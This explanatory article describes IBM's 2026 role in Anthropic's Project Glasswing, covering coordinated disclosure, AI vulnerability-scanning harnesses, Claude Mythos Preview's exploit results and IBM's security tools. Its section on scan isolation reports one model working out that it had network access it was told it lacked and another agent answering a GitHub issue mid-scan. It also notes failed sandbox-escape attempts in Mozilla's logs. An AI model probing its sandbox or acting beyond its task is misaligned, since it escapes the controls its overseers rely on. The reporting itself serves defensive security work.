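# IBM in Project Glasswing: its 2026 work on AI-driven software security

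## How software flaws are found, reported and fixed

IBM announced on 19 May 2026 that it had joined Project Glasswing, a programme in which the AI company Anthropic gives selected organisations a powerful AI model to find flaws in important software. IBM said it was hardening its own products, contributing fixes to open-source projects and offering clients tools that detect and repair flaws automatically. Different people control each of these jobs, and finding a flaw is often the quickest step in removing it. The announcement is hard to judge without knowing the rest of the process.

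A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to break in, steal data or disrupt a system. Many vulnerabilities are in open-source software, whose code anyone may read, copy and change. Companies typically build applications by adding a layer of custom code on top of many open-source components. Each outside component an application needs to run is a *dependency*. A *maintainer*, often a volunteer, looks after an open-source project and decides which changes to accept.

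Suppose an open-source library called Satchel unpacks compressed files. Two volunteers maintain it in their evenings. Thousands of programs include a copy, among them an IBM product for handling documents and a payments application that a bank wrote for itself. Each compressed file starts with a number that gives the size of its contents. Satchel sets aside that much memory and copies in the contents without checking that they fit. An attacker can send a file whose number is too small, make Satchel write past the end of that memory, and perhaps take over the program. Satchel is fictional, but the mistake is common. On its public dashboard of flaws, Anthropic (2026) lists a similar one in the antivirus program ClamAV, where a bad count in a compressed archive causes the same kind of overrun.

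### Discovery and triage

Anyone who studies Satchel's code, including a criminal, might find the flaw first. Until recently, people searched by slowly reading code, helped by tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and record which ones crash it. *Frontier models*, the most capable AI models at a given time, now do much of the searching. They usually work as *agents*, using tools to carry out a task in many steps with little human direction. Until Satchel's maintainers learn of the flaw, it is a *zero-day*, and no fix exists.

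Suppose a researcher's model produces a report that a certain file crashes Satchel. The report is a *finding*, a suspected vulnerability that nobody has confirmed, and it needs *triage* before a maintainer can use it. To triage it, the researcher reproduces the crash, checks whether an outsider could get such a file to Satchel, looks for earlier reports of the same problem and estimates its severity. If programs only used Satchel to open files they had made themselves, the missing check would be a bug but not a vulnerability.

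Backlogs form first where people check and report flaws. When Anthropic tested the Firefox browser, one researcher confirmed the model's first bug on a separate machine, two colleagues then did the same, and the team sent Mozilla a report with a proposed patch. In that time, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a GitHub and Microsoft pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects.

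Finders often quote a *true-positive rate*, the share of checked findings that are valid. A high rate saves the maintainer little work, because the maintainer has to check every finding again. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer program that has perhaps thirty billion installations, according to *The pressure* (2026). In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the AI-assisted reports reaching curl had become mostly very good, and that people from Firefox, git, Python and the Linux kernel saw the same trend. Good reports take longer to assess than bad ones. Stenberg's October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), estimate that assessing each report takes hours to days and that the fix is usually quick after that. Several people running the same tools also report the same flaw, and the models are still weak at judging whether a bug matters for security.

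Triage ends with a severity rating, usually on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Anthropic's dashboard shows a 9.8, in the critical band, for a flaw in the chat server Rocket.Chat that let an attacker bypass the login and gain administrator rights. Red Hat, IBM's open-source software subsidiary, rates flaws as Low, Moderate, Important or Critical, according to its customer guide *Navigating Mythos and Project Glasswing Findings*. Both ratings describe the flaw in general, but the danger depends on how someone uses the software. On its *News & Alerts* page, IBM provides CVSS scores "as is" and leaves customers to assess the impact. That seems fair, because a bank that opens files from strangers is at more risk from Satchel than one that opens only its own backups.

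### The private report and its deadline

After rating the flaw high, the researcher writes privately to the mailbox of Satchel's two maintainers. This is *coordinated disclosure*, which means telling developers privately about a flaw in their software and publishing it only after a set time or a fix. The period of secrecy is called the *embargo*. A report about an IBM product would instead go to IBM's *product security incident response team*, or PSIRT. IBM describes this as a global team that takes in reports from customers, researchers, governments and other vendors, then works out a response with the people who build the product.

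This step often stalls only because volunteers have limited hours. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches, according to Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern in a Linux Foundation survey covered in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026).

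An embargo with no end would let a developer ignore the report forever, so finders set a deadline. Under the convention Anthropic described in May, they publish the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one is released within the 90 days. Suppose the researcher found and reported the Satchel flaw on 1 June. If the maintainers never replied, the details would come out on 30 August. If they released a patch on 15 June, the details would come out around 30 July, giving users about six weeks to update. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, instead counts from the day it sends the report, so its deadline is weeks later when triage takes weeks.

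In November 2026 Anthropic published shorter disclosure deadlines in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Reports it sends before 2027 keep the old deadlines.

| Situation | Reports before 2027 | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| High or critical flaw, no patch yet | 90 days | 30 days |
| Any other flaw, no patch yet | 90 days | 45 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
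| Maintainer silent, finder turns to an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Attackers already using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |

Anthropic shortened its disclosure deadline because it no longer expects a reported flaw to stay private for months. If one model can find the Satchel flaw, another probably can too. The company says such rediscovery is rising but gives no rate. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the change removes two thirds of the time maintainers had for a serious flaw.

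Project Zero is moving the same way, more gradually. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced a fixed 90-day deadline, falling to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Vendors had warned that a sudden cut would put unfixed flaws in attackers' hands, and that staff would drop more serious problems to meet the deadline on lesser ones. Anthropic gives lesser flaws more time, but Silvanovich rejects this approach on the grounds that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do, not how likely an attacker is to find it.

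In practice, the deadlines are less strict than they appear in the table. Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, allows a 14-day extension when a maintainer is making progress. In June 2026, the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that were still unpublished after Anthropic's 90-day limit. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that it was holding overdue reports of serious flaws and gave the maintainers 30 more days.

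### The patch, and what attackers learn from it

Satchel's patch is a few lines of code that compare the stated size with the real one and refuse the file if they differ. The maintainers review the change, test that it breaks nothing else and put it in a new release. In May, Anthropic said that high- and critical-severity bugs found by Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model behind Glasswing, took two weeks on average to patch.

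The fix is now *upstream*, meaning in the original project rather than in the copies that companies ship or run. Many companies run older versions that they cannot easily replace, so someone has to write a *backport*, the same fix adapted to the older code. IBM and Red Hat have since begun selling this as a service. Maintainers sometimes forget to backport a fix. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) interviews Nisimi, a researcher who looks for "backport gaps", where a security fix is in a project's main code but missing from a released version.

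Public notice of a flaw normally comes with the release of the fix or after it. The flaw receives a *CVE*, a public catalogue number, and the maintainers may publish an advisory naming the affected versions. If they release the fix without an advisory, a company that watches only for advisories will miss it. Keeping track of disclosures now takes substantial work. Hendrix and Faler (2026) note in *Bugmageddon?* that the year's publicly disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000 on 13 November 2026, more than double the total for 2025.

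Attackers can also learn about flaws from patches. Anyone can compare Satchel's new release with the previous one, notice the added size check and infer that the old version accepts a false size. An attacker can then build a file with a false size and send it to organisations that have not updated. This used to take skill and time. Silvanovich argues that language models have sped it up so much that defenders should assume, as a rough model, no delay between a patch and the first attack. Open-source projects do much of their work in public, so clues to a flaw can appear before the release that fixes it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can turn such clues into working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw).

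Project Zero has therefore dropped its 30-day wait between a patch and publication. Silvanovich argues that the wait hid little from attackers and could give users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic still waits 30 days, on the grounds that users need time to install the fix before detailed instructions circulate. The disagreement is about which attackers matter. Capable attackers need only the patch, so Anthropic's wait mainly gives users time to protect themselves from less capable ones, who may depend on the published write-up.

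Neither policy helps against attackers who found the flaw before its developers did. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the incident-response firm Mandiant estimated the mean time to exploit a vulnerability in 2025 at minus seven days, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch. This average is a poor guide to the typical flaw because it covers only flaws that attackers used, though those are the ones that harm people.

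### From the project to the user's machine

The bank in the example has Satchel in two places. Its own payments application includes the library directly, so the bank's developers must notice the advisory, find every copy and rebuild the application with the new version. An *SBOM*, or software bill of materials, lists every component and version in a piece of software, which makes the search quick. Without one, the bank may not know that it has Satchel.

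The second copy is in the IBM product, so the bank has to wait for IBM to take the upstream fix, test it and ship an update. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, identified this upstream delay as a large part of a flaw's lifetime. When a patch passes from one vendor to another, users aren't protected until they install the finished update.

Organisations are slow to install updates even when they are ready. Verizon's annual study of data breaches, summarised in Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), found that the median time to fully patch a vulnerability was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited, down from 38%. The study covered incidents up to October 2025, so the backlog was growing before Glasswing began.

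Some of the delay comes from caution. A bank tests an update before installing it on live payment systems, because a bad patch can stop payments just as an attack can. Hendrix and Faler link outages in November 2026 at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration to hurried patching, though the press coverage they draw on only suggests the connection.

### IBM's own code and shared code

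IBM both supplies the bank and uses projects like Satchel. It sells enterprise software and mainframes, the large computers that process much of the world's financial traffic. Through Red Hat, it also packages and supports Linux and other open-source programs for companies. In a press release of 28 May 2026, IBM said that it uses more than 62,000 open-source packages and has deep expertise in over 10,000, but it did not explain there how it counted them. If these figures are accurate, IBM does not claim deep expertise in roughly five out of six of the packages it uses.

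When a flaw is in code that IBM wrote, IBM can handle all four stages described on its *Security vulnerability management* page itself: discovery, triage, remediation and disclosure. It decides what to fix first, writes the patch and chooses the release date. Installing the patch is the main step that depends on someone else. IBM does not publicly confirm a vulnerability until it has issued a fix or a mitigation (a measure that reduces the risk without removing the flaw). It then normally publishes a security bulletin, but it uses other channels for some products, including its Z mainframes, and when it wants to reach entitled customers discreetly. The public bulletins therefore do not cover every flaw IBM finds in its own products.

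With shared code, an IBM engineer could write the Satchel fix on the first day and still need its two volunteer maintainers to accept it. They might be busy, want a different fix, or doubt that the flaw is a vulnerability. IBM could patch only the copy inside its own product, as open-source licences generally allow. That would protect customers using that product, but the bank's payments application would still contain the faulty version, and IBM would have to reapply its change to each new release of Satchel until the maintainers adopted it. Shipping the private fix early could also reveal the flaw to attackers before Satchel's other users had a fix to install.

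In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for corporate customers, users of the tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic said these were patched faster than the open-source flaws it had reported, largely because the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually had to go through volunteers. The size of the gap is uncertain because the corporate figure does not separate serious flaws from trivial ones, but the explanation fits what maintainers such as Stenberg describe.

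## 7 April 2026: Anthropic starts Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at attacking software to release to the public. Instead, it gave the model to a limited group of organisations so they could fix flaws in their own products and in open-source projects before attackers had anything comparable. It named the programme Project Glasswing, after a butterfly with transparent wings.

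As Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic is giving companies … access to its unreleased Claude Mythos model*, Fortune had already revealed the model in March, and Anthropic had described it in an accidentally published draft as far ahead of every other model in "cyber capabilities". Shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and five other security companies fell by 5% to 11% because investors worried that such models would reduce demand for conventional security products. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks both became Glasswing launch partners.

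### The launch terms

Anthropic named eleven partners: the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the device and chip makers Apple, Broadcom and NVIDIA; the network and security companies Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. IBM was not among them and announced its entry six weeks later. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, but Anthropic did not name them.

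Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits. After the preview period, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Anthropic sets those prices itself, so the credits presumably cost it less than $100 million. It also donated a much smaller sum, $4 million, to open-source groups that help maintainers, who have little time. The Linux Foundation channeled $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, which work on open-source security, and the Apache Software Foundation received $1.5 million.

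Anthropic also promised to report within 90 days (by 6 July) on what it had learned and any fixes it could disclose. It published a first update on 22 May.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that Anthropic did not train specifically to attack software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic's own researchers, attributes its security skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. The same improvements make the model better at writing patches, so Anthropic could not easily remove the dangerous skill and keep the useful one. Engineers at the company with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning, and a criminal with no more training could presumably have done the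 same.

The alternative was to release the model with safeguards that detect and block dangerous output. Anthropic did not think its safeguards were ready, and planned to try new ones on a less capable model first. Mythos Preview refused some requests without added safeguards, but not reliably. In *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026), the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, one of the participants, reports that the model refused to look for vulnerabilities in one project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment, although the code was the same. In late May Anthropic still believed that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

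### How an AI code scan works

The simplest way to scan a project for vulnerabilities is to ask a coding agent to find them. Cloudflare started that way in 2025 and found that it covered very little. A coding agent pursues one idea at a time, and everything it reads takes up space in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. Cloudflare estimates that one session on a project of 100,000 lines usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of the places an attacker might try. The window then fills up, and the agent may lose findings when it compresses its earlier notes. Models also tend to report flaws whether or not the code has any, and findings hedged with "possibly" or "in theory" far outnumber the solid ones.

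Companies get around this with a *harness*, a program that divides the search into small tasks, runs many agents and checks their work. Carlini and colleagues, Cloudflare and Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026), a guide for security teams, describe different harnesses, but the main steps are similar:

1. An agent maps the code. It writes down how to build the program, where outside data comes in and which inputs the program can trust. In the fictional Satchel library, strangers' data comes in where the program reads a compressed file.
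2. The model ranks the likely weak points. Carlini and colleagues had it score each file from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that reads data from the internet or checks logins may get a 5. The search starts with the highest scores.
3. Separate agents search separate parts. Cloudflare typically runs about fifty at once and gives each one a type of flaw and an area to examine. The agent guesses where the code might fail, writes a test, runs it in isolation and revises the guess. One of them might learn that a file with a false size crashes Satchel.
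4. A different agent tries to disprove each finding. It receives the claim and the code but not the first agent's reasoning, since it might simply agree. It repeats the crash and looks for a check elsewhere in the program that makes the flaw harmless.
5. The harness merges duplicates and traces each remaining flaw to see whether an outsider's data can reach it. Cloudflare considers the tracing the most important stage.
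6. An agent drafts a report in a fixed format, and people decide what to do with it. For open-source projects, Anthropic or an outside security firm triages the finding before writing to the maintainers.

The fourth step removes many false positives. Among the teams Anthropic worked with, a sceptical second agent roughly halved the share of findings that attackers could not exploit. When that agent also had to build a working demonstration, the false-positive rate fell close to zero. Anthropic does not give the number of teams or findings behind these figures. One team had a 40% false-positive rate even though it could reproduce its findings and prove them exploitable. The developers had dismissed many of the findings because they concerned attacks the project did not try to defend against. This rate is compatible with the near-zero rate only because the teams counted different things as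 false positives.

Anthropic recommends writing a *threat model* before scanning a system. The threat model defines what counts as a vulnerability in that system and whom the system trusts. An AI model can draft it from the code and past flaws, and someone who knows the system can correct it. One team reported that 90% of findings were exploitable where it had a well-defined threat model.

Cloudflare gets better findings from prompts that narrow where to look and what type of flaw to look for. This is compatible with Anthropic's warning that long checklists make the search worse, because Anthropic objects to prescribing the method. Carlini and colleagues used a prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program", after their harness had directed each agent to a different file.

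The isolation in the third step also protects everyone else. One team told its model that it had no network access when it did, and the model worked out that it could download from GitHub. Another team saw an agent answer a GitHub issue during a scan. Patches need the same care, because when Cloudflare let the model write some, a few fixed the original bug but broke something else.

### Anthropic's own results

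Anthropic announced at launch that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found by then, so Carlini and colleagues could describe only a few.

One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw was in the code that tracks which data has arrived over a network connection, and it let a remote attacker crash the machine. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the total is a better measure of what the search cost.

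Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play and convert video. The underlying mistake dated from 2003 and became a vulnerability when developers reorganised the code in 2010. Automated tests had since run the faulty line five million times without catching it. Carlini and colleagues do not consider the flaw critical and expect it would be hard to turn into a working attack. Their search of FFmpeg cost about $10,000 over several hundred runs and found several other important flaws.

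Maintainers have fixed both flaws, so anyone can check that they were real. But Anthropic picked these examples, and they cannot show how often the model is wrong or how many flaws an older model would have found for the same money.

Anthropic tested how well Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model, could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs code from web pages. It produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

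Carlini and colleagues do not give the exact number of attempts, so the success rates are unknown. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in Firefox 148. The target was a test program that imitated one part of Firefox but lacked its *sandbox*, the barrier that contains a hijacked web page. The 181 successes therefore came from repeated attempts on a weakened target and are not 181 different ways to break into a browser. Still, the gap between the two models is far too large to be due to chance.

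In a second internal test, Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a five-level severity scale. Opus 4.6 caused crashes at the two mildest levels about 250 times, and Mythos Preview did so 595 times. Mythos Preview also took full control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 never got past the third level. This rough comparison suggests that Mythos Preview was about twice as good as Opus 4.6 at causing crashes and had a much larger lead in exploiting them.

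### Results from outside Anthropic

Mozilla credits Mythos Preview with finding 271 of the bugs it fixed in Firefox 150. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla generally rates a bug by the kind of crash it causes, without building an attack. One high-severity bug is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because other defences remain. Still, 271 in one release is a lot, since Mozilla fixed only 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. Mozilla also made a sample of the bug reports public months earlier than it normally would, so outsiders can judge their quality. The sample includes flaws that are 15 and 20 years old.

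Anthropic says Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws this way as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Some of that increase did not come from the model, because Mozilla had built its own harness in the meantime, and it credits better techniques as well as better models. Other models in the same harness found roughly a third of another 111 bugs that Mozilla discovered internally and fixed in April. Mozilla's logs record many failed attempts by the models to escape the sandbox by a route that Mozilla had closed with an earlier design change.

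In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reports that the model had a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a 32-step simulated takeover of a corporate network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company. A newer version of Mythos Preview, which partners also received, finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

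In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of writing exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months). Epoch AI was less sure about the model's lead in finding flaws. Partners found many more flaws after Glasswing began, but they also had up to $100 million in credits to spend on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort.

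Several results support that doubt. Other frontier models that Cloudflare ran through its harness found a fair number of the same bugs but usually failed to combine them into a working attack. The security startup AISLE reported that even small public models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large project. In curl, which other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no evidence that the model was better at finding issues than earlier tools.

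So there is strong evidence for a leap in exploiting flaws but only weak evidence for a similar leap in finding them. The ability to exploit flaws still helps defenders, because a reported flaw takes much less time to check when it comes with a working demonstration.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. It outperformed Mythos Preview in a test of full attack scenarios, completing 36.7% of runs compared with 29.2%. By October, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 to security professionals it had vetted.

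### The argument over restricted access

Anthropic's case for restricting the model rests on timing. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as fuzzers did. In the short run, they think attackers could gain more if AI companies release such models carelessly. They also expect others to build similar models soon, so the restriction could only give defenders extra time. Going by Epoch AI's estimate, that would be roughly seven months, because developers who kept to the earlier trend would have matched Mythos Preview around November 2026. That is long enough to write and ship many patches, but probably not for every customer to install them. The independent developer Simon Willison accepted the argument on launch day, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

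The security expert Bruce Schneier and co-author David Lie raised the main objections ten days later, in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). They thought it sensible to let the largest vendors patch first, and saw holding the model back as a sign of seriousness. But they objected that one private company was deciding which infrastructure to defend first, while people who depend on a hospital or a power grid had no say. They also argued that models work best on software like their training data, such as browsers and Linux, and need specialists' help with medical devices and industrial control systems, which differ more from that data. In their view, about fifty organisations cannot supply all that expertise, and an attacker who has it could use a similar model to find what they missed. They wanted funded access for academics and civil-society researchers, with independent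 audits.

Some participants shared the concern about who gets access. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* argued that the best security tools had long gone to organisations with large budgets, and that maintainers needed them too. Anthropic let maintainers apply through a separate programme. Sharing the results was another problem. In May, the congressman Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic changed its policy on sharing findings amid this pressure.

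The restriction also made Anthropic's claims hard to check. At launch, Anthropic reported that expert reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Schneier and Lie pointed out that this figure does not show how often the model flags sound code. In May, Anthropic partly answered them by reporting that about nine in ten of the serious open-source findings its reviewers had assessed were valid. For some flaws it could not yet describe, it published cryptographic hashes of the hidden files. These let it prove later that it had the files in April, but Carlini and colleagues concede that they prove nothing about the files' contents.

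Schneier was harsher elsewhere. In April, Schneier on Security's *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* called the launch a PR play. In June 2026, his *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* complained that Anthropic was still asking for trust instead of releasing details, and flatly denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The complaint about missing details is fair, but the denial goes further than the evidence, since the curl result concerns a single, heavily scanned project and Epoch AI left the question open.

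In November the economist Thomas Mosk published *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study comparing the twelve launch organisations and IBM with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The organisations with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the others and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%. This was because the total number of flaws grew while the number exploited did not change. Defenders may have found the extra flaws before attackers did, or they may have found flaws that attackers would never have used.

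Mosk also followed independent researchers, who had no access to the model. Once the programme began, those who had worked only on the Glasswing organisations' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it, and their reports on other vendors' code rose to roughly 2.5 times the earlier level. This shift probably gave companies outside the programme some protection. The size of these effects is uncertain because Anthropic did not choose participants at random and Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules. Because the study compares organisations with and without access during a restricted release, it cannot show what would have happened if Anthropic had given the model to everyone, including attackers, in April.

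## April and May 2026: IBM's tools for automated detection and response

On 15 April 2026, eight days after Anthropic announced Glasswing, IBM launched a security assessment and a service called IBM Autonomous Security, both designed to help customers defend against attackers who use frontier models. On 19 May, when IBM announced that it had joined Glasswing, it also promoted Concert, which ranks vulnerabilities and helps install patches, and Concert Secure Coder, which checks code as a developer writes it.

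### The assessment and Autonomous Security

As IBM (2026) described the assessment at launch, its consultants and their technology partners examine a company's systems and policies for security gaps, weaknesses specific to AI and routes an attacker could take. The client receives a ranked list of measures, including temporary safeguards for flaws that have no patch yet, and decides which to carry out. IBM announced no price and published no checklist or sample report, so it is hard to tell how the assessment differs from an ordinary security audit.

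Autonomous Security is a service in which several AI agents can act without waiting for the client. They work through the client's existing security tools, whichever vendor made them. The agents use information about the client's software and running systems to work out how an attacker could get in. They then enforce security policies, look for unusual activity and contain threats "with minimal human intervention". They also send their results to the systems the client uses to track risk and compliance. IBM did not say at launch which actions need a person's approval. This is a serious gap because containing a threat can mean anything from blocking one address to disconnecting a payment server.

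IBM has explained more about an older system, the Autonomous Threat Operations Machine (ATOM), which coordinates many agents in its security services. IBM's launch announcement does not mention ATOM, so ATOM is only a rough guide to the new service. When a security tool raises an alert, ATOM lists investigation tasks, gathers missing facts and decides what to do. IBM's *How agentic AI enables an autonomous SOC with minimal human involvement* explains that automation cannot start until the system has identified the machine involved, such as a critical server or an employee's workstation. Analysts traditionally looked this up by switching between screens. IBM's *Autonomous Threat Operations Machine (ATOM)* claims the system automates 85% of first-level security work, which is mostly sorting alerts.

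The trade press did not treat the April launch as a breakthrough. Security Point Break's *IBM Joins Stampede to Sell AI-speed Cyber Defense* described it mainly as a sign of where the market was going, and noted that it came a day after OpenAI announced a security model for vetted defenders. CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks were already promoting their own security agents. According to TechInformed, IBM stood out mainly because it sold its version through consultants and did not tie it to IBM tools.

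### Concert

IBM has sold Concert since 2024. On 5 May 2026, at its annual conference, it announced a larger Concert platform in public preview, according to IBM's *Think 2026* (2026). The platform has six parts, including Concert Protect, the one that handles vulnerabilities. TechTarget's *IBM Bob AI coding agent ships, HashiCorp AIOps previewed* describes the platform as a way to connect tools from IBM's acquisitions. Rob Thomas, who runs IBM's software business, told reporters that Concert had attracted a lot of attention since the news about Mythos.

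A technical lab that IBM provides for learning Concert and a customer announcement by IBM (2025) together show how the product works:

1. Concert collects SBOMs, security scans, public CVE data and information about the customer's applications and machines. From these it maps which components run where and how outsiders can reach them.
2. It combines the results of different scanners, points out duplicates and gives each vulnerability a risk score.
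3. Generative AI drafts a patching plan that takes account of dependencies between systems and of maintenance windows, the agreed times when a system may go offline.
4. Concert writes change requests in ServiceNow, a common system for managing IT work, and the customer's experts approve them.
5. After approval, Concert runs scripts that install the patches during the maintenance window, then records the results.

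IBM's *Automated patch management* limits the last step, automated patching, to operating systems (Windows Server, Red Hat Enterprise Linux and other versions of Linux). Patching for containers (applications packaged with everything they need to run) and for programming-language environments is still on the roadmap. Automated patching would therefore not cover the fictional Satchel library, which is built into the bank's own payments application. Concert could find the copy through the SBOM and open a ticket, but the bank's developers would still have to rebuild the application.

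Even so, finding the copy and opening the ticket can be valuable. IBM's lab cites Equifax, the American credit-reporting company that lost data on 147 million people in 2017. The attackers used a flaw whose patch had been available for months. Equifax's security team knew about it, but the company did not patch the affected systems. IBM says a tool like Concert could have prevented the breach. Nobody can test that claim, but it is sensible to address that kind of failure by listing the affected machines and making someone responsible for each one.

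After the May launch, IBM added a feature to Concert Protect called "proof of exploitability", also as a preview. It combines information about the code, the network, user permissions and protections on the running system to determine whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in that customer's environment. In one IBM demonstration, it reduced more than 5,700 scanner findings to 12 that needed immediate attention. This would save a lot of work if the 12 were the right ones, but IBM does not say how anyone checked the findings it set aside. "Proof" is also a strong word for the method IBM describes, which correlates data about the environment, whereas the strictest harnesses described earlier required an agent to build a working attack.

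IBM also argues that tools like Mythos can find flaws but cannot validate or prioritise them at the scale of a large company. The claim about validation is too broad, because Anthropic and Cloudflare both use a second agent to check findings. But source code alone does not show which of the bank's servers run it or what stands between them and the internet. Concert's map is meant to supply this information, and it can take in findings from any scanner or model.

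### Secure Coder

IBM put Secure Coder into public preview on 5 May. It runs inside the VS Code editor or Bob, IBM's AI coding agent, and examines the code and settings a developer is working on, along with any open-source packages they use. It looks for vulnerabilities, unsafe configurations, packages with known CVEs, and secrets such as passwords left in the code. It ranks the problems by business impact, explains them, and suggests a fix or a safer version of the package. Secure Coder also sends the findings to Concert so the security team can see them.

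IBM has published little about how the detection works. A screenshot on IBM's product page shows a report from Kubescape, an existing open-source scanner, so at least some of the findings probably come from conventional tools.

The developer is the first person to review a fix, before it enters the shared code. Secure Coder can also apply some fixes itself, through what Fritz (2026) calls "controlled auto-resolve options" in *IBM Concert Secure Coder*. Fritz, writing for IBM, says the controls preserve trust and leave a record for auditors, but does not say which fixes the tool may make without approval.

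Fritz also described the preview as an early look, with more features planned for general availability. Two weeks later, in the 19 May press release, IBM listed Secure Coder among the defences it was providing to clients and did not mention that it was a preview. The product page offers a 30-day free trial but gives no date for a full release.

### Ranking two flaws by business risk

Suppose the bank has two unpatched flaws, both in software that came with its Linux operating system. The first has a CVSS score of 9.8 because it can let an attacker take over a machine through the printing service. But it is on an internal reporting server where the bank has switched printing off, and a firewall blocks outside connections. The second scores 6.5. It is in the encryption software on the payment system, which anyone on the internet can reach, and it lets a stranger read small pieces of the server's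 memory. If the bank's staff patched in order of CVSS score, they would patch the reporting server first.

IBM's product pages list some of the factors in Concert's risk score, such as exposure, known attacks, the importance of the service and the sensitivity of its data, but not the formula. A simple substitute multiplies a flaw's severity by the chance that someone exploits it in this environment and by the importance of the system. This formula and the numbers here are illustrative.

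| | Reporting server | Payment system |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (CVSS, 0 to 10) | 9.8 | 6.5 |
| Chance of exploitation here | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| Importance to the bank (1 to 5) | 2 | 5 |
| Risk score | 0.2 | 19.5 |

The payment system now ranks first by a factor of about 100. Severity barely affects the result, because the two severity scores are fairly close while the chances of exploitation are very different.

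The ranking is therefore only as accurate as the map behind it. If an employee had turned printing back on and opened the firewall without Concert noticing, the actual chance of exploitation on the reporting server might be 0.6. Its score would then be 11.8, sixty times higher. It would still rank second, but the bank could no longer safely leave it for months. Attackers can also combine flaws. Someone who broke into another machine inside the network might reach the reporting server from there, and IBM warns that frontier models are getting better at linking minor weaknesses into a complete attack.

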